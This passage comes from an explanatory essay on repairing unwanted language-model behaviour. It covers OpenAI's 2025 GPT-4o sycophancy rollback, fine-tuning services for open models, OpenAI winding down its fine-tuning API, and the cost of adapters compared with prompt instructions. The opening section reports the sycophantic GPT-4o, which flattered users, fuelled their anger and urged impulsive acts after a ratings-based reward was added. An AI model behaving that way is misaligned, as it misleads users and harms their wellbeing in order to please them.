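A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more harmful behaviour within days because it could return to a good earlier version. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

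OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent this. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model trained to get good ratings should be expected to get them in a trial too, just as BERT passed new cases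 of the functionalities it had been trained on.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, shows that the old prompt told the model to try to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old prompt and called the new one an antidote. The company later said that the "vibe" line had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary measure. An improvement after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence that the old prompt caused the problem.

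Rolling back to a widely used version is safer than releasing a new repair, but it also removes the rest of the update, which in this case included changes to memory and more recent data. A rollback would have been much less practical for the goblins. They had built up over several generations of models, so OpenAI would have had to give up months of other improvements. Changing the prompt was the fastest option in both cases, but it didn't change the training that had produced the habit.

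After the rollback, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when its measurements look good.

### What a holder of open weights can do

Someone with a model's weights can train against a habit without knowing which reward produced it. The main obstacle is the size of the best open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, so few organisations can train it on their own machines.

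Training services rent out the hardware. One of them, Tinker, handles four operations: generating text, calculating how the weights should change, updating them and saving the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains that customers write the rest of the training program, including the loss. They could therefore train an agent's actions without training its reasoning, as Sandha and colleagues did with Nemotron. Customers own their data, and the company promises not to train on it.

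Tinker also publishes ready-made training methods. One is self-distillation fine-tuning, from researchers at MIT, in which a model learns from its own answers with expert examples as a guide. It raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at using tools from 42.9% to 70.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 63.2%. The method is promising for repairs because de la Fuente and Conmy found that a Qwen model kept its abilities better when the added general data consisted of its own answers.

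Other companies offer similar services. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises supervised and reinforcement training for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and lets customers own the result. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* describes a service on Amazon Bedrock that accepts fine-tuning jobs in OpenAI's format. In May 2026, Microsoft listed Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b among the models its customers could fine-tune in preview.

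A language model can now do much of the specialist work. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, its model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, writing the tests, preparing the data, comparing training plans and correcting its own mistakes. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). The prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%, which is a good sign for that task, but a developer would still have to check for regressions elsewhere.

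These services also retire models. On June 12, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab withdrew Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, both of which researchers have used to test repairs. On November 2, Fireworks AI (2026) removed a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash from its shared training service, though customers could still train it on dedicated machines. People who have saved the base model and their adapter can still run both elsewhere.

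### What customers of private models are losing

Customers of a private model can't move a repair in this way, because the developer keeps the weights. Until recently, they could at least pay OpenAI to fine-tune some of its models. OpenAI is now closing this service in stages:

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that had never run one |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
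| January 6, 2027 | Everyone else |

Existing fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, so a model fine-tuned just before the fine-tuning service closes will last less than ten days. OpenAI announced this date on October 14, 2026, giving three months' notice. Under its policy, generally available models get at least six months' notice unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI had already scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on October 23, according to its *Deprecations*.

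In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. The customer will lose the trained model but keep the training examples and test cases, which are often the expensive part. The customer can use them to repair an open model or to write and test a prompt for a private one.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Customers can't transfer their fine-tuning to it, since OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists training only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The closure will also make it harder for outsiders to repeat several studies of inoculation prompting and hidden misalignment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

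Other developers have offered fine-tuning for particular models. Amazon began offering it for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in 2024, and Google has let cloud customers tune some versions of Gemini. These offers may not cover the newest Claude or Gemini models.

Restricted access also makes some failures harder to measure. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide log probabilities, which show how probable each token was under the model. For example, CheckList's invariance tests ignored changes in probability of less than 0.1. A customer of Astra would have to estimate such changes by asking the same question many times, which costs more.

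### Labelling, training and retesting

For many small repairs, people's time costs more than computing. HateCheck's annotators made five judgements on each of 3,901 cases, or 19,505 in total. At 20 seconds per judgement, that would take about 108 hours. Some repairs need far less labelling. Malon and colleagues started with ten examples of a bug. A patch written as a sentence was sometimes as effective as more than 100 examples.

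Training prices are easier to calculate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, for a total of 3 million tokens. At the rates in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, this costs $2.21 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and $96 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI charges its remaining fine-tuning customers $75 for the same amount of training on GPT-4.1. Mixing in an equal amount of general data to prevent forgetting doubles each price, and most developers will need several attempts.

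A model's total size is a poor guide to the price of training it. GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion for any one token, so it costs the same to train as Qwen3.5-4B, which uses all 4 billion of its weights.

Retesting can cost more than the repair because each held-out functionality or class needs its own training run. Holding out each of HateCheck's 29 functionalities and 11 classes in turn takes 40 extra runs. At about 3 million tokens per run, these runs would cost about $88 in total for GPT-OSS-120B and $3,840 for Kimi.

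Holding out several functionalities at once, as McCoy and colleagues did with their sentence types, takes fewer training runs than holding out one at a time. But if a group contains related functionalities, the model also loses examples that might have helped it, so the test becomes closer to holding out a whole class.

Checking instructions in a prompt the same way only requires running the test cases again. At 1,000 tokens per case, the input for HateCheck's 3,728 final cases would cost about $1.23 with GPT-OSS-120B and $22 with Kimi.

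### When an adapter becomes cheaper than a longer prompt

Instructions cost almost nothing to add, but the user pays for them on every call. An adapter has a one-time cost and needs no extra text. If the adapter costs T dollars more to make than the instructions, and an input token costs c dollars, the adapter becomes cheaper after

N = T / 600c

calls, for instructions of 600 tokens. That is close to the average of about 650 tokens that Luz de Araujo and Roth's instructions added to their prompts.

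Many services also offer *prompt caching*. The service stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and charges less when another call starts with the same text. The table uses Thinking Machines Lab's prices and the training run of 3 million tokens. In the last two columns, T also includes $2,000, an invented figure for the extra labelling and testing that the adapter requires.

| Model | Input price per million tokens, normal / cached | Calls to recover training cost, no caching | Same, with caching | Calls to recover training and $2,000 of work, no caching | Same, with caching |
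|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.33 / $0.066 | 11,200 | 55,800 | 10.1 million | 50.6 million |
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.30 / $0.03 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 11.1 million | 111 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $6.00 / $1.20 | 26,700 | 133,000 | 582,000 | 2.9 million |

An adapter recovers its training cost quickly on any of these models. With the cost of labor included, it makes financial sense only for a busy service or an expensive model. Kimi's adapter costs the most to train but recovers its full cost soonest, because each token it saves is worth more.

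The calculation assumes that both repairs work equally well and that the repaired model costs no more per token than the original. The second assumption often fails. OpenAI charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. The ordinary version costs half as much, at $0.40 and $1.60, according to PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026). Let P be the number of input tokens without the instructions, and O the number of output tokens. Without caching, the fine-tuned model is cheaper per call only if

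0.80P + 3.20O < 0.40(P + 600) + 1.60O,

which simplifies to P + 4O < 600. A call with 300 input tokens and a 100-token answer gives 700, so fine-tuning would never pay for itself, however many calls the customer made. A classifier that reads 200 tokens and answers with one gives 204. It would recover a $15 training bill after about 95,000 calls.

For OpenAI's newer models, customers have no adapter to compare with, but they can calculate what the instructions cost. For a million calls with 600 extra tokens, the prices are:

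| Model | No caching | Every call reads from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $6,000 | $600 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1,200 | $60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $60 | $6 |

The cost with caching is slightly higher, because OpenAI charges extra to store the text. With GPT-6.1 Sol, storing a token for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs a twentieth of that normal price. Two calls within the half hour cost 1.30 times the price of one uncached call, compared with 2 times without caching. Storage for 12 hours costs 2.5 times the normal price, so it takes three calls to save money. Neither option saves money on a tool that someone uses once a day.

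At Luna's prices, losing fine-tuning will hardly raise a customer's bill. The loss matters more for failures that instructions don't correct. For example, mistakes about who "he" and "she" refer to became more common when Luz de Araujo and Roth added their rules.

### Repeating the repair on the next model

An adapter only works with the weights it was trained on, so its owner has to recover its cost before changing models. Over six months, the GPT-OSS-120B adapter in the example would need about 56,000 calls a day to recover the training bill and the $2,000 of work, or 278,000 with caching. The next adapter would cost less if the labelled examples were still useful.

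New models arrive much faster than that. OpenAI released seven general-purpose models between September 3 and November 17, 2026, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol. Prices also change quickly. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, so it takes five times as many calls to justify the cost of an alternative to instructions. In September, the price of cached input halved in the week between the releases of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

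A newer model may be easier to repair. On an investment-analysis task, Inkling 2 Small took 75 training steps to match its predecessor's score after 200, and its final score was higher. The newer model may not have the original failure at all, so the developer should run the old tests before training it.

Prompts are easier to move to a new model, although OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to check them for unnecessary text. GPT-6.2 also changed how OpenAI's interface handles the field many developers use for instructions, so an old repair could behave differently even with the same wording.

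Even customers who keep the same model may have to repeat their tests. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and recommended that affected customers rerun their evaluations. Any instructions customers had written to work around the bug might now be unnecessary or harmful.

Customers need their own copies of their tests and prompts. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the closing date for its evaluation platform and its service for storing reusable prompts. It told customers to move their evaluations to Promptfoo, a separate tool, and their prompts into their own code.
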